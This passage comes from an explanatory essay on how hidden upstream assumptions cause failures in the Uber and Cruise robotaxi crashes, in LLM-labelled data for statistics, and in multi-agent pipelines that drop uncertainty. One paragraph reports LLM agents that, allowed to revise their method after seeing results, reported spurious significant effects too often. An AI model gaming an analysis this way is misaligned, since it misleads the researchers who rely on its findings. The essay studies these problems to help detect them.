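The woman was walking across the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown this. But the software changed her label at least seven times, and after each change it had no track from which to predict her path. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software used the goal attached to "vehicle" or "bicycle" and predicted that she would move along the road. As a result, until 1.5 seconds before impact, the planning stage received only paths that missed the car.

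Because the software recognised the hazard late, the braking stage had too little room to stop the car. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it would have had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

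The braking stage then added its own one-second delay. Uber was worried about false alarms, so when an emergency called for braking beyond the limits, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact speed. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

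If the software had braked as hard as its limits allowed from the moment it recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been roughly 31 mph, or roughly 22 mph with the faster build-up of braking that Uber adopted later. Both figures ignore the time the brakes take to respond. The braking settings therefore affected how severe the crash was, but with the 7-metre limit in place, only an earlier prediction would have let the car stop in time.

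### Which rule mattered more

The crosswalk rule applied to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the software never gave the woman that label. This suggests that the discarded track contributed more to the crash than the rule did. But the NTSB describes the rule in two ways. In one passage, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which would mean that the rule also affected the label. In another, the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not predict that they would cross mid-block, which would make the wrong label a separate failure.

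Uber later simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, by which time it had changed both rules. That version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation doesn't show how much each rule change and the correct label contributed.

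### Causes outside the software

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

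It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had no safety division. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the video of its operators. It had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

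Several assumptions in this chain were dominant at once, because changing any one of them would probably have changed the outcome. The assumption that an operator would always be watching may also have hidden the others, since an alert operator could correct a bad prediction before it did any harm. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for jaywalkers, but it had not programmed its software to account for jaywalkers.

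### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the cause, and Cruise (2024) released its findings. After a collision, the car's software estimated where on the car the impact had occurred and chose a response accordingly. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to a pull-over into the outermost lane. The software located the impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was almost completely hidden from the lidars, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards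 the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed still.

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, which matches what the NTSB found in Tempe. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis of the same reports, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited for its remote support staff before moving. They connected within five seconds, but the car had already begun to pull over. It stopped only because the trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, which the software detected as a loss of normal control. Otherwise,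 it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The reports also describe an assumption earlier in the chain, where the Cruise software compared each road user's predicted path only with the car's own planned path. Nearly two seconds before the first driver hit the pedestrian, the software had predicted paths for both of them that were consistent with a collision. But it could not represent the possibility that two other road users would collide and one would land in front of the car.

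### Why the sensitivity index would be zero

If Uber's engineers had run a global sensitivity analysis before the Tempe crash, they would have varied a list of numbers, such as the lidar's range, pedestrians' walking speed, the maximum braking force and the length of the braking delay. But the instruction to discard the track was part of the program, so it would have been the same in every run.

Let R be 1 if the software discards the track and 0 if it keeps it. The total index of R depends on how much the output varies when R changes and every other input stays fixed. If R is 1 in every run, its index is zero, however strongly it affects the output. In practice, the rule would not appear in the results at all, because nobody had listed it as an input.

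As an invented example, let Y be the number of seconds before impact at which the software recognises the hazard. Suppose Y averages 1.2 seconds if the software discards the track and 4.2 seconds if it keeps it, and the other inputs give Y a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds in both cases. With R fixed at 1, the variance of Y is 0.09, and the listed inputs account for all of it. If the engineers set R to 0 in half of the runs, the variance rises by 1.5², or 2.25, and R explains 96% of the total. If they set R to 0 in only 5% of the runs, R still explains 83%.

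The percentage depends on how often the engineers choose to switch the rule off, and there is no natural probability for that. A flip test is easier to interpret because it only requires checking whether the car stops in time with and without the rule.

Leaving a rule off the list of inputs can also distort the indices of the inputs on it. When the software treats a relabelled object as stationary, the object's walking speed has no effect on the predicted path. In scenes where the label keeps changing, walking speed would therefore have an index close to zero, and the engineers might conclude that measuring it more accurately was pointless.

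### Turning the rule into a switch

Engineers can test a rule by adding it to the list of inputs and giving it two values, on and off. Rennels and colleagues did something similar when they built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from alternative components, which let them vary the damage function.

Testing every combination of Uber's two rules would have taken four runs. Switching off one rule at a time might not have been enough, because if the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, switching off only the crosswalk rule would have changed nothing, and the rule would have looked harmless. Ten rules have 1,024 combinations, but testing a baseline, each rule switched off alone and every pair switched off together takes only 56 runs.

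Recorded sensor data are enough for this test until the altered software first does something different, such as braking early. After that, the car would have been in a different place and its sensors would have recorded different things, so a simulator has to supply the sensor data from that point. Replaying a recorded run of a language-model agent has the same limitation.

Noticing that a rule exists is harder. One way is to list the outputs that each stage can never produce. Uber's prediction stage could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and Cruise's planning stage could not anticipate a crash between two other road users. Neither limit was a number in a settings file.

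### Forcing wrong labels

Another test keeps the rules the same but gives them wrong input. The engineer takes a recorded scene, replaces one stage's correct output with a wrong one, and runs the later stages on it. In a scene like the one in Tempe, the engineer would label the pedestrian as a bicycle, a vehicle or "other" and check whether the car still slows down. This measures how much the rest of the chain depends on the classifier being right, and it doesn't require a better classifier.

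The test should keep the wrong label steady in some runs and change it every few tenths of a second in others. A steady wrong label would have let Uber's software build up a track, and the test might have missed the rule that discarded the track when the label changed. A changing label would have triggered that rule every time.

For Cruise, the label to force in a test is the location of the impact, which the software classified as front, rear or one of the two sides. An engineer could have simulated a frontal collision with a pedestrian and passed the later stages a side-impact label instead. The simulated car would then have pulled over with the pedestrian underneath it.

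The same test would have found no problem with another Cruise label, the type of object the car had hit. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable classification of the pedestrian played no part in the decision to pull over, although the poor tracking of her position did.

Forcing a label shows what a mistake would cause, but engineers also need to know how often the classifier makes that mistake. Even a rare error deserves attention if the car's response to it could kill someone.

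### Scenarios outside the assumed conditions

A scenario test puts the whole chain in a situation that the design does not account for. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo system either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

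These tests came after the crash, when everyone knew which scenario to try. Before a crash, testing depends on which scenarios people think are worth trying. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking the pedestrian through the San Francisco collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that such judgements should not override a methodical safety process. Ordinary driving is also a slow way to find these cases, since the crash caused the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving.

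Reports from the people who watch the system at work are a better source of scenarios. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, so an engineer who asked them about their experience and simulated what they described could have found the problem without knowing about either rule.

Tests also have to be repeated after software updates. An earlier Cruise recall involved an error in how the software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, a January 2023 release introduced the error, and Cruise fixed it that March.

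### What the companies and regulators changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It went back to two people in each car, installed cameras that detected when the driver looked away, and set up a safety department.

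Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require developers to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and that NHTSA evaluate them. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing risk before they could start testing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise said one reason was the department's complaint that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. NHTSA (2023) recorded that supervised test cars had already received an update and that Cruise would repair the driverless cars before they returned to service. Uber had already sold its self-driving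 division to Aurora, another developer, in a deal announced in December 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### End-to-end driving systems

By 2026, several developers, including Tesla and the British company Wayve, were using end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns from recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, with few or no hand-written stages in between. This removes rules like Uber's, but the network can learn an equivalent assumption. If its training data contain very few people crossing mid-block at night, it may respond badly to them, and engineers will not be able to trace the failure to a line of code.

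Cruise's software already used an end-to-end deep-learning model, but only for the prediction stage. As the pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane before the first collision, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left the car less time to react to whatever happened next.

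Engineers can't switch off a learned assumption the way they could switch off Uber's crosswalk rule. They can force a wrong label only if the network produces intermediate labels, as some designs do to help with training or inspection, and even then the final output may not depend on those labels. The closest equivalent to switching off the assumption is to simulate the same street with and without a crosswalk, or the same pedestrian with and without a bicycle, and compare the resulting paths. Engineers can also retrain the network without one group of recordings, much as Hsiang's team removed one country at a time, but this takes much more computation for a large network than for a regression.

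Scenario tests work on either kind of system because they only require observing the car's behaviour. They become more important as a system has fewer readable rules. Developers can still add explicit rules around a learned driving model, such as speed limits, map boundaries and instructions for what to do after a collision. Cruise's pull-over came from such a rule, outside the learned prediction model, and the company's engineers could have tested it with a switch or a forced label.

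## Language models that label data for later statistical analysis

Researchers now use language models to label data for statistical analysis. For example, a political scientist who wants to know whether one party attacks its opponents more than another can ask a model to mark every speech that contains an attack. The researcher can then use those labels in a regression that compares the two parties, and publish the conclusion.

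Before labeling begins, the researcher chooses a model, writes a prompt and sets options such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. This configuration is an upstream assumption of the settings kind. The regression receives only the resulting labels.

In September 2025, Joachim Baumann, Dirk Hovy and colleagues published *Large Language Model Hacking*, a test of how often the configuration leads to a wrong conclusion. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models they tried, and for about 50% with the smallest. The term "LLM hacking" is modelled on "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The term also covers cases where researchers pick one sensible configuration in good faith and get a wrong answer.

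### 2,361 hypotheses, tested with two kinds of label

Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had human labels. In one task, the labeller decides whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use the labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Each of the 2,361 hypotheses similarly divides a set of texts into two groups and compares how often a label occurs in each. The regression is

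logit P(y = 1) = α + βx

y is 1 if a text has the label, x indicates the text's group, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If β differs significantly from zero, the groups differ.

The team ran this regression with the human labels and again with the labels from each configuration. They used 18 models, from open models with one billion parameters to GPT-4o, and five to seven prompts per task. They took prompts from earlier studies where they could and added paraphrases. The models produced 13 million labels, which went into about 1.4 million regressions.

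The table treats the result from the human labels as correct and gives the error rates for the best and worst models.

| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The model's labels show a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | The model's labels miss a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Type S | The model's labels show a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
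| Overall risk | (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2 | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion, averaged over all the configurations the team considered reasonable. The average gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Picking conclusions at random would give a risk of about 62%. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank. In the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk only from 37% to 32%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

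Someone who wants a particular result can do much more damage by choosing the configuration that produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one tested configuration produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration failed to detect it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some configuration produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases. Yet for nearly every hypothesis, some other configuration gave the correct answer.

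### How accurate labels lead to a wrong conclusion

Errors in the labels do the most harm when they are more common in one group than the other. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a language model that reads patients' records to find a side effect of a drug. A comparison of the drug with another treatment is reliable only if the model makes errors at the same rate for both groups of patients. Different models make different errors, so the estimated effect also depends on which model the researcher chose.

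Suppose two parties gave 1,000 speeches each, and 20% of each party's speeches contain an attack. A model finds 80% of the attacks in both sets. It also wrongly marks 5% of party A's other speeches and 10% of party B's, perhaps because B's speakers are more sarcastic. The model's labels are 90% accurate overall, but the share of speeches labeled as attacks is 20% for A and 24% for B. In a regression, this difference would be statistically significant in about 58% of such samples. With 10,000 speeches per party, it would be significant practically every time, because more data reduces the random noise but not the gap between the error rates.

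Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured a similar effect in language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt were about right with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, the 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The intervals had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt, much as the climate researchers' bootstrap had centered on results from the faulty Uzbek records.

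Accuracy scores are therefore a weak safeguard. In Baumann and colleagues' data, some labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still had a risk of 50%. High agreement among the human labellers did not predict a low risk either.

### A small share of variance and a reversed finding

Baumann and colleagues also analysed what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt contained worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and how detailed it was accounted for 0.01%. They also report that a few paraphrases can make almost any finding look significant. Both results can be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

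Suppose a team tests 100 hypotheses with two wordings of the same prompt.

| Number of hypotheses | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right | Right |
| 30 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Wrong |

Wording A gives a wrong conclusion 36% of the time and wording B 34%. If a wrong conclusion counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. Each wording's average is 0.01 away from the overall average, so the wording explains 0.0001/0.2275, or about 0.04%, of the variance (its first-order index). But for ten of the hypotheses, the wording alone determines the conclusion, so a researcher studying one of those ten would find that it explains all of the variance.

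The total index works better here. The variance between wordings is 0.25 for each of the ten hypotheses and zero for the other 90, so it averages 0.025 and the total index is 11%. The total index is 250 times the first-order index because wording A does harm in some cases and wording B in others, so the effects nearly cancel in the average.

Baumann and colleagues' two features also don't capture a prompt's exact wording. Two paraphrases with the same level of detail count as the same prompt, so neither feature could explain a difference between them. The whole analysis explained only 15% of the variance in whether a conclusion was wrong.

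Messing found the same pattern in a test of whether chatbot answers are safe. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, but its interaction with the choice of judge contributed 12.4%. The choice of judge alone contributed 43.8%. The share due to prompt wording also depends on which prompts the analyst includes, just as the ranking of DICE's inputs depends on their ranges. On a multiple-choice exam, differences among four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Adding a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, would have raised that share to 70%.

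A small change in the labels can reverse a conclusion near the significance threshold. Suppose a model marks 300 of 1,000 texts in one group and 260 of 1,000 in the other. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, is 0.046, so the difference is significant. If a paraphrase of the prompt changes the counts to 297 and 261, a shift of only four labels out of 2,000, the p-value is 0.073 and the difference is no longer significant. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 70% when the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05.

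Trying several configurations makes a false positive more likely. If each had an independent 26% chance of producing one, five attempts would produce at least one 78% of the time. Real configurations share some errors, so the true figure is probably lower. The variance share can still help someone decide what to improve across many studies, but a researcher with one finding needs to run a flip test on it.

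### Replications and newer models

The models Baumann and colleagues used date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much stronger. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on the same 3,000 tweets. They kept the definitions the same and varied three things that most researchers would consider minor: whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

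The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 3,000 tweets extends 1.7 percentage points either way, but allowing for the model and design widens it to 17.7 points. Showing six tweets at a time raised the hate-speech share in three models and lowered it in four, so no single adjustment would correct for this effect in every model.

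Repeating the same configuration did not reveal any of this, because the answers hardly changed between runs. The models' stated confidence did not reveal it either, and asking the models for their confidence changed the labels. The design of a labelling task also affects people, but the share of tweets labelled as hate speech varied 1.9 times as much for the language models as for human labellers on the same tweets.

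Reiter and colleagues measured shares and did not run regressions on the labels, so their results do not show how often the labels would lead to wrong conclusions. If a design raises the share equally in both groups, the difference between the groups may remain, but researchers have to check that it does.

Prompts can matter as much as these design choices. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), reordering the clauses of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms had almost no effect.

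In *Language Model Hacking*, a blog post about the Baumann study, Dallas Card accepts that configurations can produce widely different results but questions the headline rates. The human labels may themselves be wrong, and a good model may sometimes be more reliable. About half of the hypotheses compared groups of texts that were split automatically, such as long and short texts, or texts with and without a certain word. Text length may itself affect a model's labels, which would create differences that might not appear in a real study. Card expects it would be much harder to hide a large, well-known effect with a good model and a sensible prompt.

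These objections weaken the 31% figure more than the finding that configurations disagree, because comparing configurations with one another does not require human labels. Card also describes a parallel study by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues at Purdue University, which found that regression results varied widely between models.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Researchers can keep the model's labels and correct for its errors by having people label a random sample of the texts. Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced one such method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It replaces each label with

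ỹ = g + (R/π)(y − g)

where g is the model's label, y the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher selected it for human labelling. The regression then uses ỹ.

Suppose people check a random tenth of the speeches, so π is 0.1. A speech that nobody checked keeps the model's label. If the model marked an attack and the person found none, ỹ is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. On average, people catch one in ten errors of this kind. The nine uncaught errors add 9 to the total and the caught one subtracts 9, so the errors cancel. This works however biased the model is, as long as speeches are selected at random with known probabilities and the human labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the human labels contain errors.

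The occasional values of −9 also add noise, which makes real differences harder to detect. A related method called prediction-powered inference limits this noise by giving the model's labels a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as λ times the average of the model's labels on the texts nobody checked, plus the average of y − λg on the human-labelled sample, where y is the human label and g is the model's. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the researcher can choose the value that gives the least noise.

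In the two-party example, suppose people and the model both label another 100 random speeches from each party. The table shows what each method would give, in percentage points, using the best λ for each party.

| Labels used | Average difference found when there is none | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, 1,000 per party | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Human only, 100 per party | 0 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
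| Both, with correction | 0 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

The uncorrected labels give a precise but biased estimate. The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate would usually fail to detect a real difference of 5 points. It is still more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the model's labels add information. For party B, it is about as precise as an estimate from 164 human labels.

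Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. Simply combining them with uncorrected model labels left a false-positive rate of 30–38%, and even 100 human labels alone produced fewer false positives. Design-based supervised learning reduced false positives substantially, and a related method that sends people the texts the model probably got wrong brought them down to the intended 5%. But correction missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected combination did. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of error was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

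Card finds this surprising, since in theory the corrected estimate should usually be at least as good as one from the same human labels alone. Yang and colleagues likewise found that most studies needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before design-based supervised learning became worthwhile. One likely reason is that the theory applies to large samples, while a researcher with few human labels has to estimate the correction from those few. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from a standard correction when the model's preferences were weakly related to people's. The original paper on design-based supervised learning reported low bias and nearly correct confidence intervals on 18 tasks, so the dispute is mainly about how much the model's labels add.

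Researchers can calculate in advance how many human labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this, which reduce to the usual ones when the model's labels carry no information. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) suggests keeping the probabilities the model assigns to every possible label, instead of only the most likely label, to get more from each model label.

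### Running the analysis with many configurations

A researcher can also run the whole chain with every reasonable configuration and report all the results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If 50 of 60 configurations show a significant difference in the same direction and none shows the opposite, the conclusion depends little on the configuration. If 20 show a significant difference in one direction, 10 show one in the other direction and 30 show none, a paper that reports only one result would mislead its readers.

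*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applied multiverse analysis to a published study of political attitudes and found that switching models changed the estimates. Some configurations failed outright, and some models produced unusable text instead of answers in the required format. Published papers rarely mention such failures, even though researchers have to decide how to handle the missing labels.

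Card doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable configurations, and running them all can be expensive. Reiter and colleagues suggest comparing at least two defensible designs and repeating the comparison for each candidate model. This can reveal a problem but cannot measure its full size. Agreement among configurations is also limited evidence, because if every model labels sarcasm as an attack, all the configurations will lead to the same wrong conclusion, and only a comparison with human labels will reveal the error.

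Running many configurations does not help if the researcher then reports only the most convenient one. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) shows this problem when language models are the analysts. Eleven models analysed simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and each could revise its method after seeing the results. They reported a significant effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments instead of the expected 5%. When they had to commit to a method before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%.

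*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their prompt and settings in advance and commit to using a model that does not exist yet, so that they cannot tune the prompt to it. Its experiments use 11 configurations to check whether false effects depend on the prompt, the sampling settings or the number of items in each request.

### Language models in place of people in A/B tests

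Some companies want to use language models in place of the people whose behaviour they measure. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page or headline to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their responses. In the language-model version, a model simulates each user from a profile, and the company runs the same calculation on the model's responses.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) examined when A/B tests that use a language model's responses in place of people's correctly estimate the effect on people. They tried the method on an archive of real experiments from the website Upworthy. The model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. After the researchers used human data to learn how the model's responses relate to people's, the estimate matched the human effect.

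This calibration depends on two assumptions. Once the model's response and the user's profile are known, the version shown must give no further information about how the person will respond. The relationship learned from past experiments must also hold in the new one. If a new headline annoyed people in a way that the model's response did not reflect, the calibration would miss the annoyance, and more simulated data would not reveal it. Past experiments can expose some failures, but a company cannot confirm the assumptions for a new kind of change without testing it on people. Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on simulated responses is "correct only by assumption", while a test on people is correct by design.

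Their equations hold the model, prompt and sampling settings fixed and omit them from the notation. This keeps the mathematics readable, and the paper discusses these settings separately as design choices. A company that copied only the equations would treat the settings as a fixed input. Reiter and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jamie Cummins of language models that simulate survey participants. Across 66 configurations, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

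Simulated customers can also give more precise estimates without behaving more like real customers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, had a language model choose whether to buy products at different prices, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option as well as its final choice. If a price cut raises the probability of buying one brand of nappies from 1% to 49%, a model that always picks the likelier option still picks the rival, so its choices show no effect. Using the probabilities reduced the computation needed to estimate price sensitivity accurately by a factor of up to 20. But the estimate describes the model's own price sensitivity under one prompt, and Sun and Zhang leave open whether real customers would respond the same way.

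## How uncertainty disappears between language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a search engine. In a chain, each agent passes on a search query, a plan or a draft answer, and the next agent receives that choice without any indication of how close the decision was. People rarely check these intermediate outputs, whereas a researcher who gets thousands of labels from a language model can ask people to check a sample.

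### A near-tie and a sure choice look the same

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must choose one of three search queries. It assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case, and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the first query both times, so the search engine receives the same input.

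No later check of the query can recover the difference, because any score calculated from the text alone is the same in both cases. A later agent may notice that the search results look thin, but it cannot tell from them how the earlier agent chose the query.

The handoff's tidy form also makes it easy to trust. In another of the paper's examples, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the searching agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next agent receives a clean fact with no sign that the question had two possible answers. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering".

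Uncertainty can disappear at several points. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows signals of uncertainty inside a single model request, between software components, and from the software to people. In its example, a staff member asks whether a contractor can have an exception to the policy on buying laptops, and the search finds rules for employees but little about contractors. If the software records that gap, it can search again, send the draft to a reviewer or add a warning. Otherwise, human oversight cannot restore the missing signal later. The survey recommends recording what a signal refers to as well as its value, since a model's confidence in its draft is different from the share of the policy that the search covered.

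### What survives four kinds of handoff

Shi and colleagues tested how much information about a model's uncertainty remains after a handoff. They used Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question uncertain if its answers varied widely. A second program then tried to recover that label from the contents of the handoff.

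The table gives the program's accuracy and its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen settled one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Contents of the handoff | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubts | 0.785 | 79.2% |
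| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Adding a confidence score to the bare answer helped little, while adding a written description helped much more. Passing on the model's internal state worked best, but this requires access to that state and a next agent that can use it. A team that combines agents from several companies would usually have to rely on text.

These figures come from one small model. They show that a program could detect the doubt, but not that a second agent would do anything useful with it. Knowing how hard a question was would not have helped much to predict when the model was uncertain, because it was uncertain on 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones.

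### A misread request

Suppose a manager asks a team of agents, "How did our sales in Georgia change last quarter?" The company sells in both the American state and the country. The first agent picks the wrong Georgia 20% of the time. The second fetches the figures, the third calculates the change and the fourth writes the report. Each of these three is right 98% of the time, given the reading it received. The chance that the report is right is

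0.8 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.75

The fourth agent might state 98% confidence, which would be accurate for its own step. Every agent after the first treats the reading of "Georgia" as fixed, so none of their estimates include the 20% chance that the reading is wrong.

The manager might check the report by having three separate groups of agents do the last three steps. If all three groups start from the first agent's reading, their agreement mostly rules out mistakes in fetching, calculating and writing. It is not evidence that the reading is right, so the chance of a correct report cannot rise above 80%, however many groups agree.

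| Three groups of agents | Chance that at least two are right | Chance of being right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| All inherit one reading | 79% | 80% |
| Each reads the request afresh | 85% | 98% |

These figures assume that errors are otherwise independent and that groups that make different mistakes reach different answers. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because agents built on the same model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

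Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that votes add separate evidence only if they are independent once the truth is known, and that any number of perfectly correlated votes counts as one. They describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2026) that reconstructs which messages each agent saw, estimates whether the agent would have voted differently without them, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed.

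### UProp: a step's own doubt and the doubt it inherits

Two recent methods try to carry doubt forward. The first, from Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, splits the uncertainty of each decision in two. For a task x and decisions y₁, y₂ and so on, the uncertainty of decision t is

H(yₜ|x) = H(yₜ|y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one decision reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the uncertainty that remains when all the earlier decisions are known, which an agent's own confidence usually reflects. The sum over all earlier steps i is the inherited uncertainty. The split mirrors the law of total variance, with entropy in place of variance.

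In the Georgia example, suppose the second agent can fetch only two sets of figures and picks the wrong set for its reading 2% of the time. The total uncertainty about which set it fetches is 0.75 bits. The second agent contributes 0.14 bits, and the first agent's reading contributes 0.60 bits, about four-fifths of the total.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would require trying every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it from samples. At each step the model generates ten candidate decisions. The program picks one at random according to its probability, carries it out and moves on until the task ends, then repeats the whole process to get ten complete runs. A step's own uncertainty is the average of −log p over its candidates. The inherited part from an earlier step is

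−log Σₙ K(d(y⁽ⁿ⁾, y⁽ᵏ⁾))

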